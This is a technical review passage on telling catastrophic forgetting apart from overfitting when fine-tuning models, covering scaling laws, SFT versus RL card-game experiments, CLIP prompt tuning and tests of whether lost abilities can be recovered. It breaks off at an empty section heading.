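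Fine-tuning can also help a model recover test answers it seemed to have forgotten. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of the GSM8K test questions into the early part of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After fine-tuning on GSM8K's ordinary training set, which did not contain the test questions, most of the contaminated models again scored higher than the clean ones, by more than 2 points. Test questions in the fine-tuning data itself can hide overfitting completely. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks scored an average of 10.8 points higher on those benchmarks than one trained on 15,000 clean examples.

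To control for contamination, Kocyigit and Yildirim used a second test of the same ability, with questions the model had not seen. For GSM8K they used GSMPlus, which consists of altered versions of the same problems. Fine-tuning on example answers widened the contaminated models' lead on GSM8K but not on GSMPlus. Comparing the two scores can also help explain a drop in performance. If a model's score falls on the original questions but holds steady on the altered ones, the model has probably lost memorised answers rather than the ability to do arithmetic.

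## How do the two respond to more data and larger models?

More target data should reduce overfitting, because a larger sample is harder to memorise and contains fewer accidental patterns. Its effect on forgetting is harder to predict. If the two problems respond differently, developers can also tell them apart by varying the size of the target dataset. The best evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

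### Fifteen hundred runs

Bethune and colleagues fitted laws for forgetting and overfitting to the same set of runs. They built five models using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights, and pretrained each on web text at roughly 100 tokens per weight. They then fine-tuned each model on twelve kinds of text from the Pile, including research papers, company emails, computer code, Wikipedia and the generated maths problems of DM Mathematics.

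For each of twelve kinds of text, they trained five models on five amounts of target data, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, with five levels of replay (0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 per cent of the training mix). All 1,500 runs used full fine-tuning, with a constant learning rate of one thirtieth of the model's peak rate in pretraining.

The pretraining loss had no turning point, unlike the U-shaped held-out loss. Without replay, it typically rose throughout fine-tuning.

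Both laws use losses measured at the point in training where held-out loss is lowest, so all the forgetting they describe occurs before any harmful overfitting. Stopping training at the best point for the target task therefore doesn't prevent any of this forgetting.

### The two laws

The first law gives the pretraining loss at the end of a run:

L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)·N)^α + E.

L₀ is the base model's pretraining loss, D is the number of distinct target tokens, N is the number of weights, and p is the replay share as a fraction (0.01 for 1 per cent). The other letters are constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each kind of text. (A and B are unrelated to the data distributions A and B defined earlier.) A sets the overall scale. A larger β means that forgetting grows faster with more target data, and a larger α means that it shrinks faster with model size. B measures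 how well replay works. In this formula, a replay share of p has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the number of weights by 1 + Bp.

E is a rise of 0.05 or 0.06 that remains no matter how small the target dataset is. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, which improves the model, and returning to a higher rate undoes some of that improvement, even if the model trains only on pretraining data.

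The second law gives the held-out loss:

A / (N^α·D^β) + E.

D and N mean the same as before, but A, α, β and E take new values, and E is now the minimum that the loss approaches as data and model size grow. The formula omits the replay share p because p had little effect on this loss.

D is in the numerator of the first law and the denominator of the second, so more target data raises the pretraining loss and lowers the held-out loss. The fitted exponents have this pattern for all twelve kinds of text, but its strength varies greatly. Ten times as much target data multiplies the data-dependent part of forgetting by 1.3 for Wikipedia and by 3 for a collection of old books. The same increase removes 35 per cent of the held-out loss above the floor for DM Mathematics, but only about 2 per cent for medical abstracts.

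The laws fit well, with average errors of 0.49 per cent for the pretraining loss and 0.89 per cent for the held-out loss. These are percentages of the whole loss, so if the pretraining loss is around 3, its average error is about 0.015. That is negligible compared with a rise of 0.7, but not compared with a rise of 0.02.

### A worked example

The constants for DM Mathematics show how lopsided the exchange can be. In the law for the pretraining loss, A is 389, B is 9,135, α is 0.74, β is 0.44 and E is 0.06. In the law for the held-out loss, A is 16.03, α is 0.06, β is 0.19 and E is 0.88. For the smallest model and 3 million target tokens, the held-out loss is

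16.03 / (41,000,000^0.06 × 3,000,000^0.19) + 0.88 = 0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21,

and the rise in pretraining loss without replay is

389 × 3,000,000^0.44 / 41,000,000^0.74 + 0.06 = 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70.

N and D have to be plain counts. Entering them in millions would give a held-out loss of 11.3, which is worse than the 10.4 from guessing at random.

The table repeats the calculation for ten times as much data, for 1 per cent replay and for the largest model.

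| | Held-out loss, 3M target tokens | Held-out loss, 30M | Rise in pretraining loss, 3M | Rise in pretraining loss, 30M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41M weights, no replay | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| 41M weights, 1% replay | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 1.27B weights, no replay | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 1.27B weights, 1% replay | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A rise of 0.70 in the loss on ordinary web text means that the model gives the correct next token about half the probability it used to, taking the geometric mean over tokens. A rise of 1.82 means it gives about a sixth. For the small model, ten times as much maths text lowers the held-out loss by 0.12 but raises the loss on web text by a further 1.12.

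Replay at 1 per cent removes nearly all of that damage. Of the 0.08 that remains at 3 million tokens, 0.06 is the constant E, so the part caused by the maths text has fallen from 0.64 to 0.02. DM Mathematics is an extreme case because it looks so unlike web text. For Wikipedia, with the same model and amount of data, the data-dependent part starts at about 0.10, and 1 per cent replay only halves it.

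Replay at this level also needs very little text. In the typical run that Bethune and colleagues plot, the model had trained on about 600,000 tokens of pretraining data when it reached its lowest held-out loss, at around 1,800 steps. But when they restricted the pretraining text available for replay and used a large target dataset, the model trained on the same replay text many times and overfitted to it, and the pretraining loss rose again.

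### More data or more steps?

The first law does not separate the effect of more target data from the effect of longer training. A model takes longer to overfit a large dataset than a small one, so it reaches its lowest held-out loss after more training steps. Bethune and colleagues say they put D in the numerator because these extra steps take the model further from the base model. A run on 30 million tokens therefore differs from a run on 3 million in length as well as in data.

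The laws don't cover two comparisons that would separate these causes. One would stop both runs after the same number of steps, and the other would stop the larger run as soon as it matched the smaller run's best held-out loss. If the number of steps is what matters, both runs in the first comparison should show about the same amount of forgetting. Experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues suggest this, since they found no more forgetting with heavy repetition than with fresh examples at a fixed number of steps.

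The opposite responses still help with diagnosis, provided each run stops at its own best point. If a developer collects more target data and the held-out score improves while old abilities decline, that is the normal result and no reason to suspect that the new data is faulty.

An earlier scaling law has the same confound. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. He varied the LoRA rank from 8 to 256, and each run lasted 260 steps of 32 examples. One target dataset was OpenOrca, which contains answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a wide range of instructions, and the other came from 100 news articles newer than the model. He measured forgetting by how well the fine-tuned model predicted the base model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text.

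Forgetting rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell. Each 0.1 drop in that loss came with about 0.17 more forgetting on OpenOrca and about 0.11 more on the news articles. Forgetting also grew with the number of steps and trained weights, following a power law plus a constant.

Kalajdzievski trained for a single epoch and looked only at the period before overfitting, so his result is further evidence that forgetting doesn't depend on overfitting. OpenOrca is the cleaner of his two cases, because he drew the 8,320 news examples from only 100 articles. That is about 83 per article, so the examples must have been very short or have overlapped.

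He concluded that neither early stopping nor training fewer weights can avoid forgetting. Stopping sooner does reduce it, but the model also learns less. His conclusion was too pessimistic about fine-tuning in general, because he varied only the rank and the number of steps, and other changes do move a model off his line. In the worked example, 1 per cent replay cuts the rise in pretraining loss by almost 90 per cent without changing the held-out loss. Joshi and colleagues moved models off the line without replay, by changing the learning rate and batch size.

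Like a KL divergence, his measure counts every difference from the base model. After fine-tuning on OpenOrca, the model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 per cent, but it gave the same answer as the base model on 67.2 per cent of the questions. Other changes were clearly harmful. The base model refused 32 of 50 harmful instructions, while the version trained on OpenOrca refused 16.

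### Model size and overfitting

In the laws of Bethune and colleagues, model size N is in the denominator of the held-out loss, so the lowest loss reached falls as the model grows, even though a larger model's extra room to memorise its training examples might be expected to make overfitting worse. For DM Mathematics the improvement is small. A model 31 times as large lowers the best loss from 1.21 to 1.15, while ten times as much data lowers the small model's best loss to 1.09. Since a larger model lowers both losses in these laws, changing the model's size is a much weaker test for telling forgetting from overfitting than changing the amount of data.

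Their second law describes only the bottom of the U and has no term for the rise that follows. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) supplies one, for models that see a small specialised dataset repeatedly during pretraining, mixed into general web text. If T is the total number of tokens seen so far, the held-out loss on the specialised text is

(a·T^−b + c) + g·T^h.

The bracket is the training loss, which falls towards c, and the last term is the generalisation gap, which keeps growing. All the letters other than T stand for positive constants once the share of specialised text is fixed, and h is below 1, so the gap grows more and more slowly. The curve turns upward when the gap starts to grow faster than the training loss falls. Setting the slope to zero puts that point at

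T = (a·b / (g·h))^(1/(b + h)).

Baek and colleagues fitted their law to runs in which specialised text made up at most 5 per cent of the mix. It correctly predicted that a run with 10 per cent symbolic music would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, after about 23 passes through the 300 million tokens of music. In ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of dataset, the held-out loss began to rise after roughly five passes. Mixing in general text evidently makes a small dataset much harder to overfit.

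They also believe that larger models are more prone to memorising a small dataset during fine-tuning, though their evidence is indirect. Across models of 300 million to 3 billion weights, the larger ones gained more from seeing the music during pretraining, which would make sense if they had more overfitting to avoid. But the larger models still reached lower held-out losses, with or without that early exposure.

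### Do larger models forget less?

According to the first law, larger models forget far less. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of DM Mathematics raises pretraining loss by 0.70 in the smallest model but by only 0.11 in the largest. Small models fine-tuned on research papers lost up to 80 per cent of the progress they had made in pretraining. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a small model has to give up old knowledge to make room for new, while a large one has room for both.

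But their models differed in learning rate as well as size. They set the fine-tuning rate as a fraction of the peak rate in pretraining, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. The larger models therefore trained at less than a third of the smaller models' rate, which by itself tends to reduce forgetting. One of their checks is partly reassuring. When they fitted the laws to only the three smaller models, which shared a rate, and to at most 3 million target tokens, the laws predicted the pretraining loss of the two larger models on bigger datasets to within 0.83 per cent.

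Marek and colleagues isolated the effect of size more carefully by pretraining models of different sizes to the same loss on English and then fine-tuning them towards the same loss on Spanish. The larger models forgot less. The researchers then held size fixed at 6 million weights and found that longer pretraining led to more forgetting.

Both results are consistent with a limit on how much a model can store. Earlier work puts the capacity of a language model at 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can store at most about 3 megabytes. After 100 billion tokens of pretraining, such a model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty on changes to its old predictions. A model of the same size that had seen only 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish under the same penalty without losing English. In a similar experiment with mathematical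 text, replay had a much bigger effect than model size. However, most of these models had fewer than 50 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* covers a wider range of model sizes. Four models learned English, then French, then German, from 100 billion tokens of each. Without replay, the English loss rose by 1.10 in the model with 99 million weights, 0.90 at 560 million, 0.70 at 1 billion and 0.10 at 6 billion. These figures need some caution. Straight after the English stage, before another language could interfere, the largest model's English loss was 1.90 without replay and 1.20 with 25 per cent replay. A gap that wide is hard to explain and makes comparisons between the methods unreliable.

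Among models of the size that developers usually fine-tune, the advantage of scale is much less clear. *RL's Razor (2025)* reports on Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off between new learning and old abilities was the same at all three sizes. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that a 14-billion-weight Qwen model still forgot catastrophically at some training settings and hardly at all at others. Extending the DM Mathematics law to that size would give a data-dependent rise of less than 0.01 at 3 million tokens. These results don't refute the law, because the tasks and measures differ, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying it to larger models trained with other settings.

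Broader surveys of models also give mixed results. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 combinations of model and training method and found that larger models forgot somewhat less after instruction tuning and after further pretraining on code or mathematics. For large-scale training on reasoning, no single factor explained how much a model forgot. Thede and colleagues found a clear advantage for larger models in only a few abilities, mainly citing sources. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models (2025)* presents a scaling law for loss during continued pretraining, in which the term for the shift to a new kind of data stayed the same across model sizes.

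Some of the disagreement probably comes from comparing models that have learned different amounts. Kalajdzievski cites an earlier finding that larger models forget more, and suggests that this is mainly because they fit the target data better. Training time also matters. *The Importance of Being Lazy (2025)* cites work in which longer training eliminated the benefit of scale. The rest of the disagreement would make sense if size prevents only forgetting caused by limited capacity. Once a model has spare capacity, making it larger would do little about forgetting caused by a high learning rate.

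## What if the model gets worse at an altered version of the task it was trained on?

A model can keep improving on unseen examples of its target task while getting worse at a slightly different version of that task. A shifted test measures this by keeping the task but changing its rules, its classes or how its inputs look. This is where people most often confuse overfitting with forgetting. Some researchers call the drop overfitting because the model has become too specialised, while others call it forgetting because the model used to do better.

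### Kings worth ten

The best-known example is GeneralPoints, a card game that Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The model gets four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the shifted test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) in training and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 in the shifted test.

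Chu and colleagues gave a Llama model with 11 billion weights a first round of SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT on expert answers or reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the same amount of computation, success on the shifted test fell from 11.5 to 3.4 per cent under SFT and rose to 15.0 per cent under RL. The difference was larger in a street-navigation task, where the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The share of correct steps fell from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent under SFT and rose to 91.8 per cent under RL.

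Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT memorises and RL generalises. They define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but the shifted test doesn't measure copying. A model that could solve any hand in which a king is worth 10 would fail the test even if it remembered no training hands. RL's advantage also depended on a checker that flagged wrong formulas and let the model try again. RL gained 5.99 points on the shifted test with ten tries per hand, but 0.48 with one.

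In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment but tested the model throughout SFT. Llama's accuracy on the shifted test peaked at 17.5 per cent at checkpoint 140 and then declined. An earlier paper from the same project, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), reports 9.0 per cent at the end of SFT (checkpoint 1,100) and 15.4 per cent after RL. Over the same period, the held-out loss on the original game fell and then levelled off, while held-out accuracy kept rising.

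Jin and colleagues argue that this decline can't be overfitting, since the model was still improving on unseen hands from the original game. They call it "OOD (out-of-distribution) forgetting". In their account, RL mostly restores the performance lost later in SFT and rarely exceeds the early peak.

RL also restores shifted accuracy only from some checkpoints, so the claim that RL generalises is too broad even for this one game. RL needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to learn from, and with Llama it helped only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. In a similar series with Qwen-2.5-7B, RL from checkpoint 800 raised shifted accuracy from 14.1 to 19.7 per cent, but RL from checkpoint 1,300 lowered it from 17.9 to 8.6 per cent.

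The curves make the size of the drop look more certain than it is. On the test's 234 hands, Llama went from 41 correct to 21 and back to 36. In the earlier paper, Qwen went from 46 to 40 and back to 46. Chance alone typically moves a score in this range by about six hands, so Qwen may not have forgotten anything. Picking the best of many noisy checkpoints also exaggerates the peak. Llama's score moved between 31 and 41 correct (13.2 and 17.5 per cent) from checkpoint 60 to 150, but its later fall by half is probably real.

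### Forgetting since when?

The formula for forgetting given earlier compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, but in the card game Jin and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with a checkpoint from partway through fine-tuning. At checkpoint 10, Llama got none of the shifted hands right, and 80 per cent of its attempts had an illegal format. Its score peaked during SFT and was still higher at the end of SFT than at checkpoint 10. The experiment shows that Llama forgot relative to its best checkpoint, but not that it forgot relative to the base model. The result therefore doesn't meet Jin and colleagues' own definition of catastrophic forgetting, which requires a comparison with the original model.

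However, a score of zero at the start doesn't prove that the base model lacked the ability. Format errors fell below 1 per cent by checkpoint 30, and by checkpoint 60 Llama was already solving 38 of the 234 hands, three short of its peak. Much of the early improvement may have come from learning the answer format. If so, the base model could already do some of the arithmetic, and the later decline would be forgetting relative to the base model too. Retesting the base model with a few correctly formatted answers in its prompt would help settle this.

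Jin and colleagues avoid the problem in a broader experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on worked solutions from Open-R1, a public reasoning dataset, and then applied RL on maths problems. The base model averaged 55.26 on six other benchmarks, covering science, general knowledge, instruction-following, truthfulness and safety. The average fell to 51.11 after SFT and rose to 54.64 after RL. The fall from the base model's score is forgetting in the ordinary sense, but these benchmarks measure old abilities, not performance on altered versions of the target task.

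The average also makes the recovery look more complete than it was.

| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
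| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| Average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |

RL recovered 85 per cent of the average score lost in SFT, but part of that came from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA rising above the base model's level. Without those extra gains, RL recovered half of the loss. It recovered almost none of the largest loss, which was in instruction-following. The extra gains may be partly luck, since the MMLU-Pro figures are consistent with a sample of only 70 questions, in which a gain of 4.3 points would be three more correct answers.

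RL can also cause losses. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with RL for 400 steps without SFT first, its safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5.

### Overfitting to a rule

Jin and colleagues are right that Llama was not overfitting to its particular training hands, but their evidence can't rule out a broader kind of overfitting. Every held-out hand follows the same rule as the training hands, so a model can assume a king is worth 10 without losing accuracy.

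Let C be the distribution of the shifted test. As before, S is the training sample and B is the source it came from. For a model with weights θ,

L_C(θ) − L_S(θ) = [L_B(θ) − L_S(θ)] + [L_C(θ) − L_B(θ)].

The first bracket is the usual generalisation gap. The second is the extra loss from changing the task, and it can grow while held-out loss falls. Training on more hands with the same rule should shrink the first bracket, but it doesn't optimise for shrinking the second. A model with a large second bracket has overfitted to a narrow distribution, even if it hasn't overfitted to its particular training examples.

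Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether fine-tuned models keep applying the training rule when the prompt changes it. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 GeneralPoints hands, with J, Q and K always worth 10. It solved 71 per cent of new hands under that rule and none when the prompt said that the three cards were worth 5. When the researchers kept a changed rule in the prompt but marked the answers by the old one, the success rate was 68 per cent. The model could still play the game, but it was applying the old rule instead of the stated one.

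Early in fine-tuning, most models gave answers that followed the stated rule, but such answers quickly became less common. Jin and colleagues saw signs of the same change. The loss on their shifted test started rising while accuracy was still improving. They explain that the model converted the picture cards correctly less and less often, but was more likely to find a formula when it did.

The model became less likely to follow the stated rule, which is forgetting. It also came to rely on a rule that holds only in the target data, which is overfitting to the distribution. Both terms describe the same change, so a lower score on the shifted test can't show how much of each occurred.

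Lin and colleagues' remedies support both descriptions. When they varied the values of the picture cards during training and stated them in each prompt, success when picture cards were worth 5 rose from 0 to 64 per cent. Penalising the model for moving away from the original model also helped, though less. Chu and colleagues had earlier varied the training data by adding wrong attempts and corrections, but kept the card rule fixed. This did not help, and they concluded that memorisation was fundamental to SFT.

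The varied rules barely helped on the original shifted test, where J, Q and K are worth 11, 12 and 13. Success was only 6 per cent, because that test also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appear in training. Training on answers with written-out reasoning raised it to 86 per cent, against 76 per cent for RL. This is not clear evidence that SFT is better, because the reasoning came from another model that had been through RL on the same game, and Lin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method using the test scores. But the results show that the original test combines two difficulties, reading a new rule and calculating with unfamiliar numbers.

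### When the score comes back

Performance outside the target task can fall early in SFT and then recover with longer training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long written-out reasoning. After one epoch, maths scores had risen a lot, but scores in other areas had risen little or fallen. Many researchers would have stopped there and reported forgetting. Over eight epochs, several of these scores dipped and then rose above the base model's level. Instruction-following went from 64.2 to 68.9 per cent and graduate-level science from 44.1 to 63.3.

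This is the reverse of the early peak in the card game. The training data probably explain much of the difference, because training on long reasoning teaches the model habits that help in many subjects, such as checking its work. When the same researchers trained the model on a public maths dataset with lower-quality solutions, its coding score fell from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent.

Ren and colleagues also looked for overfitting by making training more aggressive. They found clear signs only when they trained for 16 epochs at a constant learning rate, twice the usual one. Scores then fell broadly, including on held-out maths. Even their standard training made the models more willing to produce harmful content. One run can therefore improve some abilities outside the target task while damaging others.

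They also point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure whether a model keeps its existing abilities rather than whether it gains new ones. Both affect performance on an altered version of the task, so a low score can mean that the model lost an ability it had or that it never learned to extend the new one.

Unequal data can make SFT look worse too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that RL usually trains on several attempts at each problem, while SFT often gets one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths, using eight attempts per problem for RL, and averaged its scores on twelve general reasoning tests. RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem did worse than RL. SFT did about as well as RL when it had as many attempts, including wrong ones, and better when a tenth of the examples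 came from a larger model.

But the other nine tenths came from the RL-trained model itself, so SFT was partly copying behaviour already learned through RL. Some of the general scores are also hard to interpret. The base model got 9.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, slightly below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten options, while Jin and colleagues report 67.1 for a model of the same name. A gap that large suggests that the scoring software often failed to find the answer, and that some of the apparent gain came from learning the format.

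*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that poor generalisation after SFT may result from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit. The evidence above supports this, but it doesn't show that SFT and RL are equivalent, since RL also trains on the model's own outputs, which tends to reduce forgetting.

### Classes left out of fine-tuning

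Image classification researchers have had the same dispute over terminology for longer. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cathedral", so it can recognise classes without fine-tuning on them. Context Optimization (CoOp) replaces "a photo of a" with a few trainable vectors and leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen.

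In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained CoOp on half of each dataset's classes, with 16 images per class, and tested it on those classes and on the remaining, new ones. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy on the trained classes rose from CLIP's 69.3 per cent to 82.7, but accuracy on the new classes fell from 74.2 to 63.2. They called this overfitting to the trained classes. To reduce it, they proposed CoCoOp, which adjusts the prompt vectors to each image and raised accuracy on the new classes to 71.7 per cent.

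Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, described the same drop as "catastrophic knowledge forgetting". They found the drop was larger on datasets where the trained prompts had moved further from the handwritten ones. Their method, KgCoOp, penalises that movement and reached 73.6 per cent on new classes. Yet they also say that methods like CoOp can easily overfit the classes they train on.

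The timing of the drop is better evidence of whether it is overfitting or forgetting than the success of the two remedies, because both remedies helped. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), CoOp's test accuracy on the trained classes rises until epoch 10 and then falls, while its accuracy on new classes falls throughout. The paper calls both declines overfitting. Under the definitions used here, the decline on the trained classes is harmful overfitting, because the model gets worse on new images of those classes. The decline on new classes starts earlier and takes the model below CLIP's original accuracy, so it is forgetting.

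Two details complicate this. CLIP's weights never changed, so the fine-tuned system has lost a behaviour without CLIP losing any knowledge, and putting the handwritten prompt back would fully restore the old accuracy. The starting score is also somewhat inflated because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, CLIP's developers had tuned the handwritten prompts using all the classes in the test data, including those the experiment treats as new.

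The word "forgetting" fits less well when the model never trained on the missing classes. Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Using Fictitious Class Representations to Boost Discriminative Zero-Shot Learners*, trained classifiers to recognise unseen classes from lists of attributes. They redefined catastrophic forgetting as a loss of accuracy on unseen classes while accuracy on seen ones holds or improves. They froze the pretrained image network for the first 30 epochs. When they then let it change, accuracy on unseen classes fell by 10 per cent on a set of animal pictures. The benchmarks' designers had also kept the final test classes out of pretraining, so a model can't forget those classes themselves. But it can lose general visual features that help it recognise them, and it can become biased towards the classes it has seen. Recalibrating its scores can partly correct that bias.

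The terminology is also unsettled for newer models that handle both images and text. Chu and colleagues trained one on black playing cards and tested it on red ones. Under SFT, its success rate fell from 23.6 to 13.7 per cent, and they again called this memorisation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) repeats their description of SFT as prone to memorising. Used this way, the term doesn't distinguish a model that remembers particular hands from one that has come to depend on black suits.

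### Choosing the word

The right term depends on which model is the reference, which distribution the test examples come from, and whether the score rose or fell between the reference and the fine-tuned model. If a model does worse than an earlier version of itself on something outside the target data, it has forgotten. If it does worse on new examples from the target source while its training loss falls, it has overfitted to its training examples. If it does well on the target source but fails an altered version of the task that a model with more varied training can pass, it has overfitted to the target distribution.

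| Result | Reference | Test | Change | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama after long SFT on the card game | Its own checkpoint 140 | J, Q and K worth 11, 12 and 13 | 17.5 to 9.0% | Forgetting since checkpoint 140 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B after SFT on reasoning | Base model | Six benchmarks outside maths | 55.3 to 51.1 | Forgetting |
| Llama trained on one card rule | Same model trained on varied rules | J, Q and K worth 5 | 0%, against 64% | Overfitting to the rule |
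| CoOp after epoch 10 | CoOp at epoch 10 | New images of trained classes | Fell | Overfitting to the sample |
| CoOp on new classes | CLIP with handwritten prompts | Classes absent from fine-tuning | 74.2 to 63.2% | Forgetting |

More than one description can apply to the same model, as with Llama and the card rule. A low score also does not always mean that performance fell. The Llama model that Lin and colleagues trained on a single rule solved only 2 per cent of hands containing a number from 14 to 19. Without a higher score from an earlier version, this is a failure to learn the harder arithmetic, and calling it forgetting would be a guess.

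## Is the lost ability erased or only out of reach?

Putting the handwritten prompt back would undo CoOp's loss on new classes, because CoOp never changed CLIP's weights. Full fine-tuning does change the weights, so a similar drop could mean either that training destroyed whatever produced the old answers or that the model still contains it but no longer uses it. If it was destroyed, the ability can come back only through training on suitable data, which the developer may not have. If it is still there, a new prompt or a small correction to the outputs may be enough.

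### Two accounts of the same drop

The first view is that fine-tuning overwrites the old ability, as training on the twos overwrote the ones in McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) states more cautiously that updates "can" interfere destructively with earlier knowledge. It notes that nearly all proposed remedies treat forgetting as intrinsic to this kind of training, and examines whether forgetting is instead partly a side effect of poor internal representations.

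On the second view, much of the ability survives fine-tuning, but the model no longer uses it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 training steps, after the model had spent tens of thousands of steps learning it. They found it implausible that so much knowledge could disappear so quickly. But the speed of the drop is weak evidence that the knowledge survives, since a few badly directed steps can do a lot of damage.

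Recovery tests are better evidence. Researchers change something about the fine-tuned model or its input and check whether the old ability returns. A recovery is convincing only if the change could not have retaught the model the ability, so the best tests supply the least information.

### One number for all the missing classes

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, restored classes lost in fine-tuning by adding a single constant. They took image classifiers trained on many classes and fine-tuned them on about half of those classes, using a new kind of image, such as sketches in place of photographs. They then tested the classifiers on all the classes, using the new kind of image. On the sketches and other artwork, accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

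To find out what had broken, they split the model's prediction into two factors. For an image x and a left-out class c,

P(c | x) = P(left out | x) × P(c | x, left out).

The first factor is the probability that the image belongs to any of the left-out classes. The second is the probability of class c when the choice is limited to those classes. Accuracy on that limited choice rose in the first few epochs and then held steady, while the first factor collapsed. A left-out class is never the right answer during fine-tuning, so training lowers the scores of all such classes by similar amounts, which preserves their order.

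Mai and colleagues corrected for this by adding the same constant to the score of every left-out class. They chose the constant without using any images of those classes, by treating some of the trained classes as if they had been left out. The table gives the percentage correct on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Classes | Base model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
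| ImageNet artwork and sketches | Left out | 23.8 | 3.5 | 54.0 |
| | Trained | 23.5 | 81.3 | 60.1 |
| Office-Home (65 classes) | Left out | 65.5 | 22.4 | 63.1 |
| | Trained | 61.8 | 88.3 | 82.3 |
| VTAB (eight datasets) | Left out | 57.4 | 39.1 | 67.8 |
| | Trained | 59.3 | 86.4 | 47.1 |

Raising the scores of the left-out classes lowers accuracy on the trained classes. On VTAB, this loss was large enough to leave overall accuracy slightly below the base model's. A more cautious way of choosing the constant lowered accuracy on the trained classes by only about a point. It still raised accuracy on the left-out classes above the base model's level on the ImageNet sets, and recovered about half of the loss on the other two.

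This is strong evidence that the ability survived in the network, because one number contains no information about how to tell a sketched violin from a sketched guitar. But Mai and colleagues tested only the new kind of image, so they did not show that the models could still classify the original photographs as well as before. The result held across a wide range of settings with plain gradient descent, but Adam and similar algorithms did noticeable damage when the settings were badly chosen.

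### Same weights, different words

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the model, so if it brings back a lost ability, that ability was not erased. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan hypothesise that a language model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the target task. A prompt unlike the target data should avoid this bias. For example, if all the target data were in English, a developer could ask the question in French. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite this work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

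If a reworded prompt restores the ability without giving worked examples or hints, the ability must still have been in the weights. A failure is harder to interpret, because another wording might have worked.

### Reading the features again

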